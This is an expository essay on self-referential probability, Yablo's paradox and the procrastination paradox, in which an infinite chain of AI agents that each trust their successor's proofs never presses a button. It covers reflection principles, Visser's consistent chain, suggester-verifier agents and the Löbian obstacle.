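### Probabilities of sentences about probability

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept classical logic and gave each sentence a probability. According to an excerpt from their paper in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they were dissatisfied with truth-value gaps because a language with gaps has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and because many sentences that aren't paradoxical end up undefined too.

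They add a symbol P to the language, so that a sentence can state, for example, that P(φ) is less than one half. They require the probabilities to be coherent. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that this means some probability distribution over models makes P(φ) the chance of picking a model where φ holds. Every theorem of the base theory then has probability 1, and if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

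Coherence alone allows the probabilities to be wrong about themselves. For instance, φ could have probability 1 while "P(φ) = 1" has probability 0. The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

- If a < P(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1.

The converse can't also hold. Let K be the sentence "P(K) < 1". If the principle held in both directions, P(K) would be less than 1 exactly when "P(K) < 1" had probability 1. Since that sentence is K, P(K) would be less than 1 exactly when it equalled 1.

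The one-way principle determines the probability of the probabilistic liar, a sentence H defined as "P(H) < 1/2". If P(H) were less than 1/2, the sentence "P(H) < 1/2" would have probability 1, but that sentence is H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were greater than 1/2, "P(H) > 1/2" would have probability 1, so H would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 1/2.

No contradiction follows from this value, because the principle only applies to intervals with P(H) strictly inside them. It requires probability 1 for "0.499 < P(H) < 0.501" and for the corresponding statement about any smaller interval around one half, but it doesn't determine the probability of "P(H) < 1/2", which can therefore be one half. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a threshold of 30% instead of one half. The sentence then has probability 30%, with a 30% chance that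 this probability is slightly below the threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. Yudkowsky hoped the principle would lead to a way around the Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors.

### Why such probabilities exist

The goal of the existence proof is to find an assignment of probabilities that describes itself, which is a fixed point in roughly Kripke's sense. The proof starts with the set of all coherent assignments that give the base theory probability 1. Any weighted average of two assignments in this set is also in the set, and so is the limit of any convergent sequence of assignments in it.

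For each assignment Q in the collection, we list all the statements "a < P(φ) < b" that are true if P means Q. We then let f(Q) be the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on this list. Q satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it belongs to f(Q), so we need to find such a Q.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees one under these conditions:

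- No set f(Q) is empty. Interpreting P as Q gives a model in which everything on the list is true, and the assignment that gives probability 1 to whatever holds in that model belongs to f(Q).
- Mixing two members of f(Q) gives another member.
- Membership survives limits. Suppose the assignments Q_1, Q_2, … approach Q, the assignments R_1, R_2, … approach R, and each R_i is in f(Q_i). If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Q_i(φ) from some i onwards. From there on, every R_i gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, so R does too.

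The third condition is why the principle uses "<" and not "≤". It would fail if we also listed statements true only at an endpoint, because a sequence of numbers below one half can have one half as its limit.

The probabilistic liar illustrates the theorem in one dimension. The corrected value of P(H) is 1 if we guess below one half and 0 if we guess above it. If we guess exactly one half, the reflection principle permits every corrected value from 0 to 1, including one half. An ordinary function with this jump gives only one value for each guess, so it might never return the number we put in.

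Kakutani's theorem doesn't provide a way to calculate the probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later defined a suitable assignment that a program could compute if it had an oracle for the halting problem, a source of correct answers about whether any given program eventually stops. No ordinary program can compute coherent probabilities over PA, because such a program could be used to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no ordinary program can do.

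There are also limits on the probabilities these assignments can give to general statements about themselves. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* notes that a contradiction follows if an assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that such an assignment can't give positive probability to the statement that it is both coherent and reflective.

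### A Yablo list about probabilities

We can write a Yablo list using probability in place of truth. For each n, let Z_n be the sentence "for every k greater than n, P(Z_k) < 1/2", and let z_n be the probability of Z_n in a coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle.

1. Z_n implies Z_(n+1), because every number greater than n + 1 is also greater than n. By coherence, z_n is at most z_(n+1), so later sentences are at least as probable as earlier ones.
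2. No z_n is greater than one half. If one were, z_(n+1) would be too, by step 1. "P(Z_(n+1)) > 1/2" would then have probability 1, by the reflection principle. Since this contradicts Z_n, z_n would be 0.
3. Suppose that every z_n is less than one half. By the reflection principle, each statement "P(Z_k) < 1/2" has probability 1, and so does any finite number of them together.

In the situation of step 3, we would expect the general statement "for every k greater than n, P(Z_k) < 1/2" to have probability 1 too. That statement is Z_n, so this would be a contradiction. But the inference from the separate statements to the general one needs a further assumption, the limit condition:

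- The probability of "for every k, F(k)" is the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(m)" as m increases.

If the limit condition holds for the sentences Z_n, step 3 is impossible, so some z_n is at least one half. By steps 1 and 2, that z_n and all later ones are exactly one half. The reflection principle then implies nothing about whether their probabilities are below one half, just as it implies nothing about H at that value.

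Earlier sentences can have a lower probability, but it must be the same for all of them. Suppose Z_n and Z_(n+1) both have probability less than one half. Z_n is equivalent to "P(Z_(n+1)) < 1/2, and Z_(n+1)", and the first part has probability 1, so Z_n and Z_(n+1) have the same probability. If the assignment also gives probability 1 to "P(Z_n) is at most P(Z_(n+1))" for every n, then every sentence on the list has probability one half.

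Without the limit condition, the reflection principle does not determine the probabilities of the Z_n. For any number c from 0 to one half, the existence proof still works when restricted to assignments that give every Z_n probability c, so at least one such assignment is reflective.

The strangest case is c = 0, where each statement "P(Z_k) < 1/2" has probability 1, but so does "some k has P(Z_k) ≥ 1/2". These probabilities are coherent because the exception can be at a nonstandard number, one larger than every ordinary natural number, as in the models of U, the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA.

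### Countable additivity and the ω-rule

The limit condition is a form of countable additivity, which requires that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs be the sum of their probabilities. For sentences, it is the counterpart of the ω-rule, which lets one infer "for every k, F(k)" from proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Under the limit condition, if all these instances have probability 1, the general statement must also have probability 1.

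We can assume the limit condition for the Z_n, for instance by adding to the base theory an axiom that all the Z_n have the same probability. The existence proof still works, and every Z_n becomes equivalent to "P(Z_0) < 1/2". All of them then have probability one half, and so does any finite or infinite combination of the claims that their probabilities are below one half.

But the condition can't hold for every sentence. K is the sentence "P(K) < 1". If its probability were less than 1, the reflection principle would give K probability 1, so P(K) must be 1. The same principle then gives probability 1 to "P(K) > 0.9", "P(K) > 0.99" and so on. With the limit condition, the claim that P(K) is above every number in this series would also have probability 1. Since K has probability 1 too, P(K) would, with probability 1, be above all these numbers but below 1, which is impossible for any number.

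*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this sentence to prove that every coherent, reflective assignment gives the standard models probability 0. In the models that such an assignment allows, P(K) is less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount. The post then drops the requirement that the distribution over models be countably additive, and constructs a finitely additive, reflective distribution that uses only standard models.

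In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024), Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb found a similar division between two systems of axioms. Both contain the usual rules for probability and a rule that whenever the system proves φ, it also proves that φ has probability 1. The first system requires only finite additivity, and all its theorems hold when interpreted over the ordinary numbers. The second adds the limit condition as an axiom. It is consistent and proves no false mathematics, but it is ω-inconsistent. The proof of ω-inconsistency adapts McGee's argument about truth.

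Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as outright inconsistency, so they recommend the first system. This seems right for probabilities of statements about the ordinary numbers. The drawback is that a finitely additive assignment can give every instance probability 1 and the general statement probability 0, and then no amount of confidence about particular cases supports the generalisation.

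Even the first system excludes some principles that look harmless, such as the principle that φ has probability a given that the probability of φ is a. With a = 1, this principle implies that if "P(K) = 1" had positive probability, K would have probability 1 given "P(K) = 1". But K is false whenever P(K) = 1, so "P(K) = 1" must have probability 0. Since "P(K) = 1" is equivalent to "not K", K has probability 1. The theory has now proved that P(K) = 1, so by the further rule, "P(K) = 1" has probability 1, which is a contradiction. The one-way reflection principle avoids this by never requiring certainty about an exact probability.

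### Ranges and frequencies

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's construction to probabilities. Some sentences then have a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. The Z_n stay unsettled for the same reason the Yablo sentences do in Kripke's theory, so the range for each Z_n is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Leitgeb's probabilistic Convention T (2008) keeps the truth predicate, so it applies to the original Yablo list. It requires φ and Tr(φ) to have the same probability. We can meet this requirement by taking a revision sequence and defining a sentence's probability as the long-run proportion of stages at which it holds. Tr(φ) holds at each stage exactly when φ held at the stage before, so the two proportions are equal. The Yablo sentences alternate between all true and all untrue, so each has probability one half.

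These frequencies can differ from degrees of truth. In Lan Wen's paradox, whose truth values repeat every three stages, A and B are each true at two of the three stages and C at one, so their probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. In Łukasiewicz logic, all three can instead be half true.

The ω-cycle liar shows that frequencies are only finitely additive. If we start by guessing that none of its sentences is true, each Q_k becomes true at some finite stage and stays true at every later finite stage, so its probability over the finite stages is 1. But at every finite stage some Q_k is still untrue, so "Every Q_k is true" has probability 0.

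## Why does an infinite chain of trusting agents never press the button?

No agent in the chain presses the button, because each one can prove that a later one will. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong turned this into a theorem about formal theories, and Yudkowsky named it the Procrastination Theorem. It applies to any infinite sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... that extend PA, where each T_n proves the trust schema for the next theory, meaning every statement of the form "if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ". Every theory in such a sequence has only nonstandard models, so none of them is sound.

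### The proof

Each agent n presses the button unless T_n proves E_n, the statement that some later agent presses. An agent that wants the button pressed but doesn't care when seems to lose nothing by following this rule, because it waits only when it has a proof that a later agent will press. Each agent's rule refers to what all later agents do, so we need the diagonal lemma to write it as a formula of arithmetic.

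T_n can now prove E_n:

1. Either T_(n+1) proves E_(n+1) or it does not.
2. Suppose it does. By the trust schema, E_(n+1) is true, so some agent after agent n + 1 presses. That agent also comes after agent n, so E_n holds.
3. Suppose it does not. Then agent n + 1 presses, by its rule, so E_n holds.
4. Either way, E_n holds.

This works for every n, so each T_n proves E_n. By the rule, no agent presses the button. Every E_n is therefore false, and each theory has proved a false statement about the ordinary numbers.

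For each particular agent, every theory also proves that the agent does not press. For example, T_17 proves E_17. That proof can be checked in PA, so PA proves that T_17 proves E_17, and hence that agent 17 does not press. The same holds for every other agent, and all the theories extend PA. So T_n proves that some agent after agent n presses, but it also proves that agent n + 1 does not, that agent n + 2 does not, and so on. T_n is therefore ω-inconsistent. In each of its models, any agent after agent n that presses has a nonstandard number.

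The four-line proof requires T_n to trust T_(n+1) only about the statement E_(n+1). T_n doesn't have to trust itself, and the proof works whether or not T_(n+1) trusts anything. If just one later agent failed to find its proof, that agent would press the button, and all the agents before it would have been right to wait.

### A consistent chain that proves falsehoods

Series of this kind do exist. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's is one, and Fallenstein notes that its consistency proof assumes the consistency of ZFC. Visser had already constructed another in 1988, a year before his paradox about descending truth predicates. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, give a version of his construction, which uses ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. Starting from PA, the definition is:

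- If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, T_n is PA plus the trust schema for T_(n+1).
- Otherwise, T_n is just PA.

Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, and the diagonal lemma again makes this legitimate. If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the second case never arises and every theory trusts its successor.

To show that T_0 is consistent, we first reason inside ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Then T_n is PA, T_(n−1) is PA plus trust in PA, and so on up to T_0, which has n layers of trust. The axioms of this finite tower are all true of the natural numbers, so ZF can prove that the tower is consistent. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", or equivalently, "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

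Suppose that T_0 were inconsistent. ZF would prove that T_0 is inconsistent, and would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent. So T_0 is consistent if ZF is. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction, because T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, and a consistent extension of PA can't prove a false Π1 statement.

Every theory in the series wrongly proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add to T_0 the assumption that ZF is consistent, then every theory in the series trusts the next. With this assumption, T_0 can prove by the argument above that no agent presses the button. But T_0 also proves E_0, which states that some agent does. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction in T_0, so T_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent. The same argument applies to the other theories.

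A model of T_0 therefore contains an unreachable number N that is the first to code a contradiction in ZF. In that model, each theory before T_N trusts its successor, while T_N and all later theories are plain PA. Agent N can't prove that a later agent will press, because such a proof would show that some later theory, which is also PA, fails to prove something, and hence that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency in the model, because it is consistent there. So agent N presses, and all the agents before it wait. Trusting the next agent is reasonable inside the model because the chain of trust ends at agent N.

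T_0 escapes contradiction because it can't prove that ZF is consistent. It can check that any particular number, such as 17, doesn't code a contradiction in ZF, so it can verify that any particular theory trusts the next, but it can't prove this for all the theories at once. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay which shows that this limit is necessary in general, even for agents that trust their successors only to be consistent. If a computer can list the theories, and PA proves the single statement "every theory in the series proves that the next is consistent", then the theories can't all be consistent.

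### Does the series need a definition?

E_n is about all the later theories, so it needs a formula that expresses "T_k proves φ" with k as a variable. Such a formula exists only if the series can be defined in arithmetic, and most infinite series can't be, since there are uncountably many series and only countably many formulas. A commenter on Fallenstein's summary of the December workshop pointed out that the proof assumes such a definition and that Yudkowsky's note does not list this assumption, and Fallenstein agreed. The commenter thought the assumption would have to hold for artificial agents anyway, and it's hard to see how a machine could use a series of theories that no formula describes.

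The commenter also argued that a series that a computer can list could never be useful, because we can always merge its theories into one. Fallenstein replied that T_0 already is that merged theory. If T_(n+1) proves φ, PA can check the proof, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves φ. By the trust schema, T_n then proves φ. Each theory therefore proves everything the next one does, and T_0 proves everything that any theory in the series proves. The commenter doubted this for theories that are not true of the ordinary numbers, but the argument doesn't assume that the theories are true of them.

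If the theories are consistent, they also get strictly weaker along the chain, because T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent and T_(n+1) can't prove this itself. An agent that uses T_0 has a good reason to build one that uses T_1, even though T_1 proves less, because it can't approve a successor that uses T_0. Fallenstein argued that if we always had to prefer a stronger theory, we could never use any sound theory, including PA, since T_0 plus "T_0 is consistent" is stronger than T_0.

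### How much trust is too much?

The trust schema covers every statement in the language, but the proof uses it only for statements of the form E_k. "Agent k presses" means that no number codes a proof of E_k in T_k, which is a Π1 statement. E_n has the form "for some k, every number fails to code a proof of E_k in T_k", so it is a Σ2 statement. Even if the trust schema covers only Σ2 statements, agents using a series of theories that a computer can list still never press, and each theory proves a false Σ2 statement.

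Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh's *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) reaches the same conclusion without a button. Call a theory Σ2-sound if all its Σ2 theorems are true. The paper proves that no computer can list an infinite series of Σ2-sound theories each of which proves that the next is Σ2-sound. Let D be the statement that such a series T_0, T_1, ... exists. If we remove T_0, the rest of the series still has the required property. Since T_0 is Σ2-sound, it is consistent with the fact that each remaining theory proves the next is Σ2-sound. T_0 also proves that T_1 is Σ2-sound, so T_0 is consistent with D. A weak theory of arithmetic with D added can carry out this reasoning, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so D is false.

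No program can follow the agents' rule exactly, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before it could press. A more realistic agent stops searching after a certain number of steps and presses. But if each agent has enough time to find its proof of E_n, nobody presses in this version either. The agents don't need much time if the instances of the trust schema are axioms, because the proofs for different agents then differ only in the numbers they contain. E_n is now a Σ1 statement, since we can check whether agent k presses by running it. Fallenstein's sound series avoids the problem by extending trust only to Π1 statements.

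Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem still holds if listing the series requires an oracle for the halting problem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) lists a version of this as an open question. Łełyk and Walsh have since shown that the answer depends on how we describe the series. If the oracle lets us find, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of T_n, there is still no series of Σ2-sound theories each of which proves "there is a next theory, and it is Σ2-sound". Such a series does exist if the oracle only lets us check whether a given sentence is an axiom of T_n.

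The button argument explains this difference. In the first case, E_n can still be written as a Σ2 statement, so each agent trusts its successor about it and the usual proof works. In the second case, confirming that a sentence is an axiom can take infinitely many checks, so "T_k proves φ" is a Σ2 statement. E_n is then more complex than Σ2, and an agent that trusts its successor only about Σ2 statements can't infer E_(n+1) from its successor's proof of it.

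With a much stronger kind of trust, it no longer matters whether a formula defines the series. The theory ACA_0 can generalise over sets of numbers as well as over numbers. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* gives a theorem about theories that extend ACA_0 and are right about every statement of the form "all sets of numbers have this arithmetical property". There is no infinite series of these theories, definable or not, in which each theory proves that the next is right about all such statements. Their language can represent any series as a set of numbers, so it doesn't need a formula that defines the series.

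### The suggester-verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares derive the same failure for their general-purpose design, in which an agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof. They call this a suggester-verifier agent. Its fallback policy assigns a default action to every observation that the agent might make, and the suggester has to prove what they call the target theorem:

- Given this observation, the expected utility of the proposed action is at least that of the fallback action.

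The agent needs a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory so that the suggester can prove things about it, but the agent never has to calculate an expected utility.

Suppose the proposed action is to build a successor of the same design, with its own suggester and its own fallback policy. The agent can prove the target theorem from three premises:

- The expected utility of building the successor is the average, over everything the successor might observe, of the expected utility of what it then does. (A separate term covers the chance that the successor stops working as designed before it can act.)
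- If the successor simply followed its fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the agent's own fallback action.
- Whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its own fallback action.

Fallenstein and Soares assume the first two premises, which are about the environment. The third requires the trust schema. Without the schema, the agent knows only that the successor will either take its fallback action or have a proof that its action is at least as good.

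The button is a simple case of this model, with one possible observation and two actions, pressing and waiting. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action. Waiting puts the same agent in the same situation one step later, so the utility of waiting is defined as the utility of whatever the agent does then. All three premises hold, so the agent can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If the suggester proposes waiting and supplies this proof, the agent waits, and it does the same at every later step.

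If the agent always waits, the definition requires only that waiting now be worth as much as waiting at the next step. A utility of 1 satisfies this, even though the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares state the example for an agent that keeps using one theory, which could prove its own trust schema only if it were inconsistent. But the proof only requires each theory to trust the next one, so it also applies to Visser's consistent series.

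An agent that can't trust its successor presses in this example only because pressing is its fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares compare their design with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-improving program that rewrites itself only if it can prove this is better than carrying on unchanged. Its fallback is to carry on, which in the button problem means waiting. Suppose its theory proved that pressing now is strictly better than waiting. The machine would press, but if it had waited, it would have found the same proof and pressed one step later, which is just as good. The theorem would therefore be false. So a Gödel machine with a sound theory never presses, even though it doesn't trust its later self.

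### Is a base case all that is missing?

In an online discussion of the paradox, one commenter compared the agents' reasoning to a recursion that never reaches a base case. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if its successor is right that it will be, but no agent independently establishes that it will be pressed. According to the commenter, the button will be pressed if the relation between agents and their successors is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors continues forever. The chain could end because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a countdown.

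The commenter is right about chains that end. The last agent has no successor, so no consistent theory that proves this can also prove that a later agent will press. The last agent therefore presses, and all the others were right to wait. Nobody has to fix the length of the chain at the start. The first agent could let the second choose any finite number of further successors, as long as each agent after that lowers the number.

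However, the commenter was wrong to call the step to "the next agent or one after it will press" invalid. The four-line proof does not use induction over the agents, so it has no base case to omit. Every line follows from theorems of T_n, but one of those theorems, the instance of the trust schema for E_(n+1), is false. An agent that rechecked its proof would find no gap, and the same proof would lead to a true conclusion if the chain had an end.

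Changing the goal doesn't supply a base case either. One suggested goal requires that the button be pressed at some step and not at the step before. With this goal, the successor will either press the button or have a proof that the goal will be achieved, so an agent that trusts its successor still waits.

### Real chains are finite

Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because passing a task on forever doesn't seem possible in real life and so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems. Finite groups of agents can also put off work, but *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, studies games in which they do so because each agent wants to do as little of the work as possible.

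Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, agreed that the problem comes from each agent leaving the task to the next, without end. Taylor still cared about the problem because an infinite sequence of agents that each trust the next would get around the Löbian obstacle if their reasoning were sound.

Taylor also thought one could probably prove that such agents act optimally if their utility function is continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Discounting has this effect. If a press is worth 1 now, one half one step later and one quarter two steps later, then waiting loses at least half the value, and an agent can't soundly prove that waiting is as good as pressing. But Taylor wasn't sure we want such a utility function. It would mean that for some number of steps t, a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as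 good as one that lasts forever.

Another reply to the objection about finite chains is that a theory from an infinite series proves falsehoods however many agents anyone builds. T_0 in Visser's series proves that ZF is inconsistent, and agent 0 could act on this even if it never had a successor. It might agree to start an important task as soon as a computer finds a contradiction in ZF, and it would never get evidence against this plan, because no finite search can show that there is no contradiction. Designers who don't want to limit the number of successors in advance have to choose theories for the whole infinite series, so the problem affects them even if the chain turns out to be short.

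*Vingean Reflection* uses formal proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor, without assuming that real agents will base their decisions on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving agents to use some form of logic when they need to be very confident about a successor's program, since logic is well suited to reasoning about programs. They also point out that the informal button argument requires only that an agent have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, regardless of how the agent works. Formal versions of this argument had already undermined two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of theories and the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues.

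## How far are the Yablo list and the chain of agents the same puzzle?

Each agent in the chain follows the rule "press unless you accept that a later agent will press". In the procrastination paradox, the agents accept whatever their theories prove, each theory implies that what the next one proves is true, and no agent ever presses. If the agents accepted exactly the true sentences, the same rule would give Yablo's paradox. If they accepted exactly what PA proves, they would all press.

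### One formula for both puzzles

Agent n presses exactly when it does not accept E_n, the statement that some agent after agent n presses. In E_n, we can therefore replace "agent k presses" with the condition under which agent k presses:

- E_n: for some k greater than n, agent k does not accept E_k.

The button and the goal no longer appear. What remains looks much like the Yablo sentence Y_n, "for every k greater than n, Y_k is not true", with "some" in place of "every" and "accept" in place of "true".

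This translation, derived from the definitions of the two puzzles, seems to be unpublished, though several of the results it leads to are known theorems. The closest thing in the literature is *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a short online note that connects Yablo's list to chains of trusting theories in a different way and doesn't mention the button.

### Accepting exactly what is true

If "accept" means "is true", E_n becomes "for some k greater than n, E_k is not true". This is the case Sorensen describes with an infinitely long queue of students, each of whom thinks one thought, "At least one student behind me is thinking a falsehood". They all think it in the same words, but "me" refers to a different student each time, so the thoughts differ in content. Similarly, the agents all run one program, and E_0, E_1 and the rest differ only in which agents count as later.

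Suppose some E_n is not true. Then no later E_k is untrue, so E_(n+1) and all sentences after it are true. But E_(n+1) is true only if some sentence after it is untrue, which is a contradiction. So every E_n is true. But then no E_k is untrue, so E_0 is false.

The statements A_n, "agent n presses", form the Yablo list. Agent n presses exactly when E_n is not true, that is, when no later agent presses. So A_n holds exactly when no later A_k holds, which is the condition Yablo imposed on his sentences. The queue and the list are therefore negations of each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one case of a general duality that Cook proved. For a wide class of sentences, exchanging "and" with "or" and "every" with "some" throughout gives a result that is paradoxical if and only if the original was.

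The results about the Yablo list also hold for the sentences E_n. In a consistent fixed point of Kripke's construction, no E_n has a truth value, by the same argument with "true" and "false" exchanged.

Under revision, the queue alternates with period 2. If we start by guessing that every E_n is true, every agent accepts that a later one will press, so nobody presses and every E_n comes out false. At the next stage, no agent accepts that a later one will press, so everybody presses and every E_n comes out true again. Any other starting guess leads into this cycle within two stages.

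A finite queue produces no paradox. The last student is wrong, because nobody is behind them, and all the others are right. So the last agent presses and the rest wait, as in a finite chain of trusting agents.

### Accepting what PA proves

Now let all the agents accept exactly what PA proves. E_n becomes "for some k greater than n, PA does not prove E_k". Arithmetic can define provability, so the diagonal lemma gives us these sentences without any new symbols, and each one is an ordinary arithmetical statement that is either true or false. In fact each is equivalent to the consistency of PA:

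1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including every E_k, so E_n is false. Therefore, if E_n holds, PA is consistent.
2. PA can carry out step 1. So if PA proved some E_k, it would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it proves no E_k, and every E_n is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 as well, because the reasoning behind Gödel's second theorem can itself be formalised in PA. So PA proves that E_n holds if and only if PA is consistent.

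Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, it proves no E_n, and every agent presses. Every E_n is then true, but no agent can prove any of them. As Fallenstein and Soares noted, agents without trust press because they have no proof that waiting is fine. By the equivalence, such a proof would have to establish that the agents' own theory is consistent.

Leach-Krouse (2011), in *Yablo’s Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, proves the same equivalence without any agents. The paper takes three well-known sentences that refer to themselves and stretches each into an infinite list:

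- Gödel's "PA does not prove this sentence" becomes a list in which each sentence states that PA proves none of the later ones.
- Jeroslow's "PA refutes this sentence" becomes a list in which each sentence states that PA refutes all the later ones.
- Henkin's "PA proves this sentence" becomes a list in which each sentence states that PA proves all the later ones.

The statements E_n are the negations of the sentences on Jeroslow's list. The list made from Gödel's sentence is the Yablo list with "PA proves" in place of "true", and Leach-Krouse shows that each sentence on it is also equivalent to the consistency of PA. So "PA proves none of the later ones" and "PA fails to prove some later one" are equivalent, while the corresponding statements about truth are negations of each other.

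PA proves that each E_n is equivalent to "PA does not prove E_n", because both are equivalent to PA's consistency. Each sentence in an infinite list that seemed to avoid self-reference is therefore equivalent to Gödel's sentence. For the agents, this means PA proves that agent n presses if and only if a later agent does. If truth replaces provability, agent n presses if and only if no later agent does, and this produces the contradiction.

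It also makes no difference whether the chain ends. The last agent in a finite chain presses because E_n is false for it. To prove that the last agent will press, the agent before it would have to prove that there is some statement PA does not prove, and hence that PA is consistent. It can't, so it presses too, and so does every agent before it.

Leach-Krouse needs only consistency to show that a theory proves no E_n. Showing that it refutes no E_n takes a stronger assumption, that the theory proves no false Σ1 statement. The theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", shows why consistency is not enough for the second result. If the agents use U, they all press, since U is consistent and so proves no E_n. But U proves that PA, and hence U itself, is inconsistent. It therefore proves, falsely, that every agent will find the proof it needs and wait.

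### The list that PA proves

Henkin's list behaves differently. Let H_n be the sentence "for every k greater than n, PA proves H_k". Leach-Krouse uses Löb's theorem to show that PA proves all of them:

1. Suppose that PA proves H_n, which states that PA proves every H_k with k greater than n.
2. Take any m greater than n. The sentences after H_m are among the sentences after H_n, so PA also proves that PA proves all of them. That is what H_m states, so PA proves H_m.
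3. This holds for every m greater than n, so H_n is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if PA proves H_n, then H_n". By Löb's theorem, PA proves H_n.

We can read this as another rule for agents. If each agent presses exactly when PA proves that all later agents press, then all of them press. There is no base case here either, but the conclusion is true.

If we replace "PA proves" with "true", each sentence on the list states that all the later ones are true. We can then consistently call them all true or all false. The T-schema doesn't determine which, whereas Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question about provability. According to the encyclopedia, turning Henkin's sentence into an infinite list doesn't remove the self-reference in Priest's sense, because PA proves every H_n and therefore proves that each one is equivalent to "PA proves H_n".

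### Accepting what a trusting theory proves

In the chain of trusting theories, E_n is "for some k greater than n, T_k does not prove E_k". Every T_n proves E_n, so no agent presses the button. The argument about PA fails for this chain at its second step. If T_k proves E_k, then T_k proves that some *later* theory is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem only rules out T_k proving its own consistency.

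| The agents accept | Finite chain | Infinite chain | E_n in the infinite chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is true | the last one presses | no consistent outcome | can be neither true nor false |
| what PA proves | all press | all press | true, and not proved |
| what T_n proves, with trust in T_(n+1) | the last one presses | nobody presses | false, and proved |

Finite chains give the same results with truth as with trusting theories, and most of the argument is the same too. T_n's proof of E_n still works if we replace "T_(n+1) proves E_(n+1)" with "E_(n+1) is true" throughout. The modified proof uses only one direction of the T-schema, "if φ is true, then φ", which corresponds to the trust schema.

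The contradiction about truth comes from the other half, "if φ, then φ is true". Once we have shown that E_n holds for every n, this half implies that every E_n is true, so E_0 is false. The trusting theories have no such principle about proof. They prove of each particular agent that it waits, but they can't prove "for every n, T_n proves E_n", because that would contradict E_0.

Ketland's theory has a separate instance of the T-schema for each sentence. Applied to the queue, it proves that E_0 is true, that E_1 is true and so on, but also that some E_n is not true. Like the trusting theories, it proves every instance of a generalisation but refutes the generalisation itself, so it has only nonstandard models.

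Those models can still differ among the unreachable numbers. Ketland's has a single exception. In a model of Visser's series, all the theories from some unreachable T_N onwards are plain PA. Agents that use PA always press, so agent N and all the agents after it press.

The main difference is in who presses on the ordinary numbers. The version with truth gives no answer, while in the version with trusting theories nobody presses. Every E_n is then false, and every theory is consistent but proves something false. This is possible because a consistent theory can prove a sentence that isn't true.

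In any infinite chain, if infinitely many agents press, each of those presses was unnecessary, because another was coming. If only finitely many press, all the agents after the last press wait for a press that never comes, and if none press, all the agents in the chain wait for one. So some agent fails to accept a true E_n or accepts a false one. Yablo's argument shows this whatever the agents accept and however they come to accept it, and the T-schema is the requirement that neither mistake occur.

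For someone who wants the button pressed, the second mistake is much worse than the first. The trusting agents make it at every step and never get the button pressed, whereas agents that use PA make the first mistake at every step and only waste some effort.

### From truth to trust

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* works with theories instead of individual sentences. In this literature, a "waterfall" is an endless chain in which each theory proves something good about the next. The note inverts Tarski's hierarchy, as Kripke and Visser had done. It has a truth predicate Tr_n for each number n, and the T-schema for Tr_n covers sentences whose truth predicates all have indices greater than n.

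In a theory that has a truth predicate for the language of the next theory, one can argue that the next theory is sound. The next theory's axioms are true and its rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs all its theorems are true. The T-schema then turns "φ is true" into φ, which gives the trust schema. A descending chain of truth predicates therefore yields a chain of trusting theories, and with it the agents' failure. The note presents this argument as a sketch that its author had not checked in detail.

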